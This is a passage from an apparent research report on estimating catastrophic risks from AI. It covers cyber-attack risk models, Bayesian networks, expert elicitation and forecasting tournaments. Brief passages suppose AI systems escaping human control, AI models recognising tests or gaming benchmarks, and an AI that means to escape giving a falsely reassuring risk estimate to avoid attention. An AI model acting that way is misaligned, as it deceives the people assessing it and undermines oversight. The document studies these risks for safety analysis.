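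The fifth step connects the indicators to the factors in the equation. An expert looks at one benchmark task, assumes that attackers have an AI system able to do that task and every easier one, and estimates each factor again. These factors include how many groups would attempt this kind of attack and how often they would get past the first stage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to these estimates. The link from a measured score to a dollar figure for damage therefore rests entirely on judgement.

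The last step is Monte Carlo sampling. For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two extremes. A program turns these into a probability distribution. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and repeats the process. Unlike Froolow's simulation, which mixed different people's answers to different questions, SaferAI's keeps each expert's answers together, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor rightly contributes some very high totals.

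### Ransomware against small companies

One of the nine scenarios is an attack by about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million to spend. They break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand about $100,000. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change this scenario. The scenario has ten factors, and the experts considered five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. They then had to revise them after a discussion.

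To save effort, the analysts left out stages that already had at least an 85% probability of success. AI could multiply each of these probabilities by at most 1.18, but three such stages in one attack could together raise the overall probability of success by up to 63%.

The benchmark scores are at the top of the network. Murray and colleagues first set them to the best results available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. This setting selects the experts' curves for AI at that level. A second setting, "saturated", assumes an AI system that can do every task in both benchmarks. The network produces three distributions of expected annual damage, for the baseline, the AI of October 2025 and saturation.

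The experts' estimates implied that AI at the October 2025 level would increase damage and that AI at saturation would increase it further. A minority of very high estimates pulled the average increase above the middle half of the simulated values. The range widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts and estimate the same scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. The estimated increases in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Moderate disagreements can grow this large partly because the estimates are multiplied together. If one person's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group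 and the damage per success are each half of another's, their estimate of the total is an eighth as large.

The same property makes it easy to calculate how much each factor contributed to a rise. The example below repeats the earlier $50 million case with invented figures for attackers who use AI.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
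| Attempts per group | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 44% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Annual damage | $50 million | $144 million | 2.88 | |

Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. When the factors are multiplied together, each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiple divided by the logarithm of the total multiple. For the probability of success, that is log 1.6 ÷ log 2.88, or 44%.

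### The other eight scenarios

Human experts estimated the effects of AI only for the ransomware scenario. Claude estimated them for the other eight, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues chart each result as a multiple of the baseline, with a bar showing the middle half of the simulated values. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the directions and comparisons more useful. The table gives these for the AI of October 2025.

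| Attack | Attackers | Expected annual damage | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateurs | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine | Many more attacks, and more convincing emails |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher | A rise overall, although some estimates fell |
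| Overloading a company's servers | About ten professionals | Higher | A rise overall, although some estimates fell |
| Ransomware, small company | About ten professionals | Higher | More groups and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | Lower | A lower estimate of the ransom outweighed a better chance of success |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading cyber-capable institutions | Higher | A larger rise in successful attacks than for the major power company |
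| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading cyber-capable institutions | Higher | More attackers, especially at saturation |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A leading state's top cyber unit | Lower | All four factors fell |

No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, because Claude's simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to attract police attention and strain the attackers' infrastructure. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so much of it would remain even with better data about one of them.

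The two falls probably don't show that AI protects large companies and weapons makers. Claude's simulated experts reasoned that existing AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, though they thought a top state unit could limit the problem. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a 5% fall in each reduces the total by 19%.

The other cause was the width of the ranges. For quantities, the program uses a PERT distribution, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $100,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1,950,000. The average is $400,000. If the estimate with AI is most likely $150,000, in a range from $50,000 to $400,000, the average is $175,000. The most likely damage rose by half, but the average fell by more than half because the second range left out the very expensive attacks.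 Murray and colleagues found that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. This could also have made some of the seven increases too small.

There are also reasons to doubt the increases. Phishing had the largest increase, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, so the estimates depend on inferring a system's skill at fraud from its skill at technical tasks. All nine scenarios also assume that attackers can use the AI system's full abilities without effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with new defences. Murray and colleagues justify these assumptions by arguing that people can still get round the safeguards on leading AI models and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Even so, the results are closer to an estimate of the damage AI could do if nobody responded than to a forecast.

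### A network for a risk threshold

In January 2026 the Berkeley group also proposed using a Bayesian network to tell when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. Many AI developers have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that these often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The group wants to replace such words with measurable variables.

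Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes the methods of attackers faster than defenders can cope, or when it changes the threat suddenly or dramatically. They divide this into six areas:

- finding vulnerabilities
- developing ways to exploit them
- stealing and abusing passwords
- reconnaissance
- improving attackers' code and processes
- social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people.

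The worked example is phishing, a form of social engineering. The variables that influence it include how well the AI model writes, how believable the message is, who the attacker is, how much phishing the defences detect and how quickly the defenders adapt. Each variable has a few possible states. The final variable might be low, medium, high or intolerable, and the network would give a probability for each state.

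Analysts could use a finished network of this kind to answer questions that a single capability test can't. For example, they could improve one AI capability at a time in the network to see which would most increase the probability of "intolerable", or strengthen one defence at a time to see which would most reduce it. They could also start from "intolerable" and work backwards to the most likely causes, as in the password example.

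Filling in the tables is harder. In August 2023 Google's security researchers reported that attackers were making very limited use of generative AI. By January 2025 they were reporting that several hacking groups used Google's AI model Gemini to write phishing messages, research targets and work on code. The two reports suggest a rapid increase, but we can't use them to measure it because the first surveyed attackers in general and the second covered only Gemini. We also can't infer from a group's use of AI how many more people it deceives. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products.

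Analysts can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of a certain kind of phishing attempt will succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 50 attempts, 10 of them successful. A field study then records 60 successes in 200 attempts. The combined estimate is 70 out of 250, or 28%. If the analyst had given the opinion the weight of 1,000 attempts, the same study would have moved the estimate only from 20% to 22%. The choice of weight matters most when data are scarce, and analysts then have the least evidence to guide it.

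Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. But the two methods can be used together, as in SaferAI's work, where a network specifies which variables depend on which and Monte Carlo sampling carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. If there are no historical data, experts can supply the ranges for the simulation, just as they can supply the probability tables in a network.

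A more important difference is that the Berkeley network includes the defenders. Its output would be harder to check, however, because nobody can observe the moment when a risk becomes "intolerable", while insurance claims or police records could at least provide evidence against a prediction of annual damage. Jackson and colleagues accept that statistics cannot settle where to draw that line and that society has to decide.

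### Loops and large tables

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. This makes it awkward to model cyber security, where attackers and defenders react to each other. For example, a company that loses a password will probably update its email filter, which makes further losses less likely. But an arrow from the lost password to the filter would form a loop with the existing arrow from the filter to the lost password.

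The usual solution is to give each period its own variables, so that a loss in January influences the filter in February. Covering a year in monthly steps would turn the example's three variables into 36. The modeller would also have to estimate how quickly companies respond to a loss and how quickly attackers get around the response. Both networks can be extended this way, but doing so requires data that hardly anyone has.

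The tables also grow quickly. A variable with two yes-or-no influences needs four rows, but one with ten needs 1,024. If each of the ten has four possible states, the table needs more than a million. Experts couldn't fill in such a table, so an analyst has to leave out influences, merge them or assume a simple rule for how they combine.

SaferAI keeps its tables small by asking for the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds given only the benchmark score and success at the previous stage. The resulting network can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but it can't produce every probability that a full Bayesian network could, such as the chance that one stage succeeded given that another did.

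The shortcut may also make the result too low, because the chain rule requires each probability to be conditional on all the earlier stages. In the earlier example of a six-step catastrophe, every step had a probability of 0.9 in one kind of world and 0.3 in the other. The correct answer was 26.6%, but conditioning each step only on the one before gives 0.6 × 0.75⁵, or 14%. The error disappears if the experts take success at the previous stage to mean that all the stages before it succeeded too, as many of them probably do.

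### What the 2026 workshop concluded

A workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cyber security, risk modelling and governance discussed both approaches. Jackson and colleagues reported the results in 2026. The group includes people who worked on SaferAI's method and on the Berkeley network, so their frank account of the problems is partly self-criticism.

Most existing risk models assume that their parameters are uncorrelated, which is hard to defend, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. SaferAI's network captures some of the correlation, since its estimates for different stages depend on the same benchmark scores, but it misses any correlation that the scores don't explain.

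Correlations between factors can have a large effect on the total. Suppose AI might multiply each of SaferAI's four factors by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If the factors are independent, average damage doesn't change. If they are all high or all low together, damage is multiplied by 5.06 or 0.06, which averages 2.56. However, the workshop report warns against simply adding correlations to the calculation, because their values may be so uncertain that they make the result worse.

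The participants also worried about the benchmarks. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 the best score was above 50%. Once an AI system can solve every task, SaferAI's network has no higher setting for a more capable system, so analysts have to choose a new benchmark and ask the experts to start again. AI models may also recognise that they are being tested, and developers may train them to do well on a particular benchmark or report only favourable results. The participants broadly agreed that researchers should design benchmarks for specific risk scenarios. They also thought analysts should update a risk model not only on fixed dates but whenever the evidence changes, for instance when a much more capable AI model appears.

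Validation is the hardest problem, since there are no past AI catastrophes to compare with either network's predictions. Even for ordinary cyber crime, damage estimates vary so much between sources that a comparison might not show whether a model is accurate. A very wrong prediction would still be detectable. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times the baseline damage when real losses have not visibly changed.

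The Berkeley group suggests testing whether a network can predict known incidents from earlier data. One candidate is a campaign in early 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. But anyone who builds the network now already knows about the campaign and may unintentionally design the network to predict it. It is also hard to tell from a single incident whether its probability should have been 3% or 30%.

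The workshop therefore looked for partial checks. Analysts can vary an input to see how much the result changes, since errors matter little in inputs that barely affect it. They can check whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. They can also compare the model's estimate for a single step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. The first two checks test whether a risk model is stable, which does not make it correct. Of the three, only the comparison with trials uses evidence from outside the model.

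Many participants also favoured building several risk models and comparing them. If two models give different estimates of annual damage but rank three defences in the same order, a government may have enough information to choose a defence. The workshop report cites weather forecasting, where forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts cannot weight models of AI catastrophes this way, because no risk model has a record of predicting them. Agreement between risk models would also be less reassuring if they relied on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

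Participants were sceptical about adding detail, which can make estimates look more accurate than the evidence allows. They also noted that the total may be best treated as a lower bound, because some scenarios are always missing. But a calculation that assumes no safeguards and no response from defenders could overstate the damage from each of the nine attacks.

### Biological attack and loss of control

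Much of SaferAI's method should carry over from cyber crime to biological weapons and loss of control, perhaps with some adaptation. Analysts can still describe a pathway, divide it into steps and identify the evidence relevant to each step. But several features of the cyber calculation depend on attacks being frequent.

Some of these models estimate expected annual damage. Ransomware attacks are so numerous that actual losses in a year should be fairly close to the expected figure, if the estimates are right. For a rare catastrophe, the two could be very different, which was Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence. SaferAI's distributions show how uncertain the experts are about the expected figure, but not how much actual losses might vary around it, which someone worried about a catastrophe needs to know. Murray and colleagues recognise this and suggest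 analysing extreme outcomes separately.

The method used in the cyber scenarios also fails when the baseline is zero, because it treats AI as multiplying an existing level of crime. Murray and colleagues mention the possibility of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant, where the baseline might be no actors and no attempts. An analyst would then have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would try.

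Biological attacks are similar, though history provides some information about them. The SaferAI method paper observes that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, the chance of going 30 years without one would be only 4%. At 1% a year it would be 74%, so 30 years without an attack would not be enough to distinguish a 1% annual chance from a much smaller one. The record also doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier.

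Researchers have nevertheless begun to make such estimates. The SaferAI paper cites work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would increase if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Trials can help researchers estimate the laboratory step. But biological attacks have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, so two teams may divide the same pathway into different steps and have trouble comparing their results.

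Loss of control fits the equation least well. The "actor" would be an AI system, so it is unclear whether a thousand copies of one AI model count as one actor or a thousand. The equation also treats success as repeatable. Suppose ten AI systems each have a 20% chance of permanently escaping human control. Multiplying gives an expected two successes, although the first might be enough to end human control for good. The chance of at least one escape matters more, and it is 89% if the ten attempts are independent but 20% if the systems are copies that succeed or fail together.

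An analyst would also need the probability that a system makes such an attempt. For ransomware, the motive is human, and there are records of how many people act on it. Cybench and BountyBench measure what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task, so they are little help in estimating what it would attempt against its operators' wishes.

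## Probabilities obtained from experts and forecasters

Nearly every published probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, either collected from specialists or reached by one person working through the argument. SaferAI used the first method for its ransomware estimates, which came from nine specialists, and Carlsmith used the second for his 5%. Expert elicitation means collecting and combining such judgements by a set procedure. Researchers can check how well the procedure works on questions that are soon answered, but this is much harder for an event that has never happened and may have a probability of 1 in 1,000.

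### Where the published figures come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion that was not backed by specific data, a risk model or an analytical argument.

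An expert's opinion isn't necessarily less reliable than a calculation. Two groups of researchers used the same simple risk model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and his co-authors rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, feasibility for a small research group, and usefulness for policy. The table shows seven of them.

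| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past performance or similar | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
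| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |

These ratings are themselves informal opinions. The methods also overlap, because an analyst with no data has to ask people for the probabilities in a fault tree or a Bayesian network.

Beard and colleagues criticize how researchers use the methods more than the methods themselves. They found that existential risk researchers often quote weak estimates when better ones exist. Surveys about AI often took place at conferences, where respondents may already have influenced one another. A few hours of practice with free tools can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few assessors reported having done any. Beard and colleagues suspect that concern for reputation is the reason, since experts who admit uncertainty sound less credible, and those who explain their reasoning make it easier for others to find mistakes.

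Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be careful, but nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. Traders therefore have no financial reason to make one, however likely extinction is. The review recommended structured elicitation instead, and named AI as a subject that particularly needed it.

### The IDEA protocol

The oldest well-known procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds, ideally until they converge. The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used, is a modified Delphi method with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

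Suppose four experts have to estimate the chance that a criminal group breaks into a certain kind of company with help from a certain AI system.

As in SaferAI's study, each expert first studies the evidence and answers alone, giving a best guess, a range and a confidence level. Considering both ends of the range reduces overconfidence. For example, if four experts' best guesses are 5%, 8%, 10% and 60%, the average is about 21%.

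The experts then discuss their answers and find that the one who said 60% had assumed the group could make ten attempts, while the others had assumed one. A 9% chance per attempt comes to about 60% over ten independent attempts, so the four hardly disagreed.

In the third step, everyone privately answers again. If the fourth expert now says 9% and the others keep their answers, the analyst calculates an average of 8% in the last step.

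Unlike Delphi, IDEA doesn't push experts towards consensus, so someone who still thinks the probability is 60% after the discussion can say so. This matters for AI because a forced consensus would hide most of what can be learned from the experts. Discussion can also distort estimates. Beard and colleagues note that some people soften their views to avoid standing out, while groups that identify with opposite sides may move further apart.

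Murray and colleagues added calibration exercises and had superforecasters question the experts about their reasons. One risk model took up to a month of part-time work from people who understood both AI and cyber crime. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes an American assessment of five nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts and took years.

Experts may also reject the question. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He pointed to other kinds of natural catastrophe, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The others could give useful estimates that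 agreed reasonably well. Manheim may have talked them into changing their minds, but his questions also produced a claim about public health measures that other people can examine, whereas he could learn nothing from a flat "impossible".

### Weighting experts by test questions

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight, while Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or can easily find out.

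Suppose two experts answer twenty questions whose answers the analyst knows, each giving ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers. One expert's ranges contain 18 of the answers and the other's only 8. The second expert is badly overconfident, so the analyst might give the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If the first then puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and the second at 20%, the weighted average is 4.8%, compared with 10.5% if they were weighted equally.

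According to Beard and colleagues, several studies have found that weighting experts' forecasts by their scores on test questions gives more accurate predictions than a simple average. This is hard to do for AI catastrophes because the test questions should resemble the real one, and nobody can score experts on past AI catastrophes. An analyst could test them on near-term AI milestones, but nobody knows how far skill at predicting next year's AI systems carries over to predicting what AI will have done by 2100.

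Other ways of choosing weights have problems too. Researchers studying sea level rise put the same questions to experts twice, two years apart, to see who gave stable answers. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing both times, or may have learned something in between.

### Averaging when experts differ a hundredfold

The choice of average hardly matters when experts roughly agree. If one says 0.1% and the other says 10%, it matters a great deal.

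The ordinary average of these probabilities is 5.05%. The alternative is to average the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Analysts normally use the geometric mean, which for two experts means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0105, which is a probability of about 1.04%

One method gives about 1 in 20 and the other about 1 in 96, from the same two answers.

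The ordinary average is right if one of the experts has the correct probability and you think each is equally likely to be the correct one. It would then give fair betting odds, as in the earlier example with two kinds of world. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the higher answer. If the lower expert changed from 0.1% to one in a million, the ordinary average would fall only to 5.00%, while the average of the odds would fall to 0.03%.

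Averaging the odds makes more sense if both experts have seen part of the truth and neither is simply right. It also has a convenient property. Suppose new evidence multiplies each expert's odds by ten. Averaging their new odds gives 9.5%, and so does taking the old average and multiplying its odds by ten. With ordinary averages, the two calculations give 27% and 35%. (The difference disappears if the analyst also gives more weight to the expert who thought the new evidence more likely.)

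Many studies report the median rather than the mean, and the median is not affected by how extreme the outer answers are. A median of 0.4% could come from a group in which nearly everyone said 0.4%, or from one in which a third said 20%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to elicit such probabilities. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part. Some were superforecasters and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

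| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. They may have had a common reason, such as a low opinion of how governments handle emergencies, or some may be more inclined to expect disaster.

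The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the results also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

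Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

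The format may be partly responsible. Participants recalled long waits for replies from anonymous teammates in comment threads, and one spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Several thought calls or smaller teams would have worked better.

Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This may not be evidence for the lower figures, because people often assume that others think as they do. If most of the group held moderate views, people with moderate views would have predicted the group well whether or not those views were correct.

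### Sceptics and worriers work together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and talking online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

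Experts and forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy would stay very small for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The small change was not all due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

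Combining the two starting medians gives very different results depending on the type of average. Their ordinary average is 12.6%, while averaging the odds gives 1.8%, and neither figure represents anyone's view.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

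Even an important discovery may settle little, because a person's current probability has to equal the weighted average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that a certain event will happen. If it does, their estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41, is still 1%. The institute's calculations suggest that a crux like this would be unusually informative, yet even if the event happened, this person's estimate would remain far below 25%.

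The groups agreed more about other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included halving the population and making most people's lives miserable. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the 250-fold gap therefore comes from disagreement about how fast things will happen after powerful AI arrives and how severe the result will be.

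### Asking conditional questions

The institute acknowledges that a list of cruxes doesn't show how people would respond to several answers at once. For example, if AI systems can copy themselves, they can probably also write and run other AI systems, so discovering the second ability might add little once people know about the first.

The institute's conditional trees project uses forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. The first question might be whether an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities by 2030. Experts then estimate the probability of the next event twice, once for each answer, and repeat this for later events. Each path ends with a probability of catastrophe.

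Engineers draw event trees to cover the ways an accident could unfold, whereas forecasters build conditional trees from the questions whose answers would most change the final estimate. Forecasters can check the early branches within a few years, but accurate forecasts on those branches don't show that the probability at the end of the path is right.

In 2025 the institute applied conditional questions to biological risk, asking how the risk would change if AI systems reached stated capabilities, and if stated safeguards were in place. To use invented numbers, an expert might give a 0.2% annual chance of a deliberate epidemic today, 1% if AI can guide a novice through the laboratory work, and 0.3% if AI can do this but suppliers screen every order for genetic material. Even if all three estimates were ten times too high, their ratios could still be right, with the capability multiplying the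 risk by five and screening removing most of the increase. A developer can also test whether an AI system has reached the stated capability.

The institute's chief executive has said that superforecasters and specialists have so far mostly agreed about biological and cyber risks from AI. This may be because these risks resemble known crimes and accidents more than extinction does.

### A good record and a tiny probability

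Superforecasters earned the name by answering questions about world events, usually no more than two years ahead. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly beyond 12 months. Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities, which would remain a problem even if superforecasters could predict further ahead.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster answers q, the expected score is:

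p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of a part due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, to the score. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 70% adds 0.01, which is more than 120 times as much.

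A thousand independent questions with a true probability of 0.1% would produce about one event. A forecaster who answered 1% every time would have expected ten, so examining these questions separately could reveal the overestimate. In the forecaster's overall score, however, the total penalty would be 0.081, the same as for being off by ten percentage points on about eight ordinary questions.

Smaller probabilities are even harder to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 0.01%. After a thousand questions, the chance of having seen no events is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is right, so seeing none would be only weak evidence for the second forecaster.

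A superforecaster's good overall record is therefore some reason to trust their judgment that an event is unlikely, but very little reason to prefer an estimate of 0.38% to one of 0.04% or 2%.

### The wording of the question

People also have trouble expressing small probabilities. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a well-known tendency to treat very unlikely events as impossible most of the time, but to give them far too much weight when asked to think about them.

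In a survey run alongside the tournament, the median answer from 912 college graduates was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of low-probability events to people from the same sample and asked them for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

Both the examples and the format changed, so the survey can't show which mattered more. The graduates probably had no settled view in either case. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds written as "1 in" some number make them think of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes.

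An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. An effect a thousand times weaker would still change an answer by a factor of 750. Until someone runs the same test on experts, part of the difference between a worrying 3% and a negligible number could be due to the answer format.

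Ambiguous wording is a problem even when the probabilities aren't small. A critic showed that the institute had asked a confusing question in a later survey of AI experts and then misdescribed the answers. The institute corrected its report.

The institute has also found that experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. This is a reason to give less weight to forecasts that rely on slow progress, but it doesn't directly imply a higher chance of catastrophe. Most of the sceptics in the collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would do so much harm so soon. Faster progress on benchmarks is only indirect evidence about whether it will.

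### Asking AI systems instead

Human experts are scarce and slow, so researchers have begun to use AI models in their place. SaferAI, for example, had Claude play five security experts. One expert's profile might describe an experienced attacker hired to test large companies' defences, and give that expert a particular way of judging problems.

Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels on questions with known answers. They showed five simulated specialists the results of many AI agents on a cyber-security benchmark and asked them to estimate one result that had been left out. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced estimates whose correlation with the true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other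 agents' results.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on two benchmarks and became negative. The panels were therefore using what they knew about the agents as well as the pattern in the numbers. Their main weakness was judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

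This is good evidence that AI models can estimate ordinary success rates but, like a superforecaster's record, it provides little evidence about accuracy on tiny probabilities. An average error of five percentage points is tolerable when estimating a success rate of 40%, but would make an estimate of a 0.1% risk useless.

Simulated panels are also easy to question and reconvene. In one comparison on ransomware, the AI panels' answers consistently differed from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons, traced the difference to an ambiguity about what the experts should assume, clarified the question and ran it again. The new estimates were consistent with the human ones. A team that had spent months assembling human experts could seldom reconvene them to answer a revised question.

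In SaferAI's study of cyber attacks, the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but if one AI model simulates all five experts and has learned something false, all five will probably repeat it. The narrow spread of answers could then make the panel look more certain than it should be.

Human experts' risk estimates rose steadily as the imagined AI system became able to do harder tasks, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. The researchers suggest that the humans may have seemed more consistent because they saw all the tasks together, which would have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

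The most serious objection is circularity, since the analyst is asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's estimates reflect its training data. That data probably includes published forecasts of AI catastrophe and arguments about them. A simulated panel's estimate of 5% may therefore do little more than repeat what people have already written, and counting it as a new opinion would count the same evidence twice.

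An AI model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and adjust its answer. Suppose a trustworthy system would put the risk of losing control at 1%, and a system that meant to escape control would also say 1% to avoid attention. The answer would then be no evidence about which system had given it. This matters most for loss of control. For ransomware, analysts can at least compare the estimates with some records of real attacks.

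Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems rule out simulated experts, given how few human experts there are, but they want people to oversee the process and test the results. One option is to have human experts answer a random sample of the same questions without seeing the AI system's answers. Using AI models from several developers would help less than it seems, because the models are trained on much of the same text.

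## What tests and near misses show about events never observed

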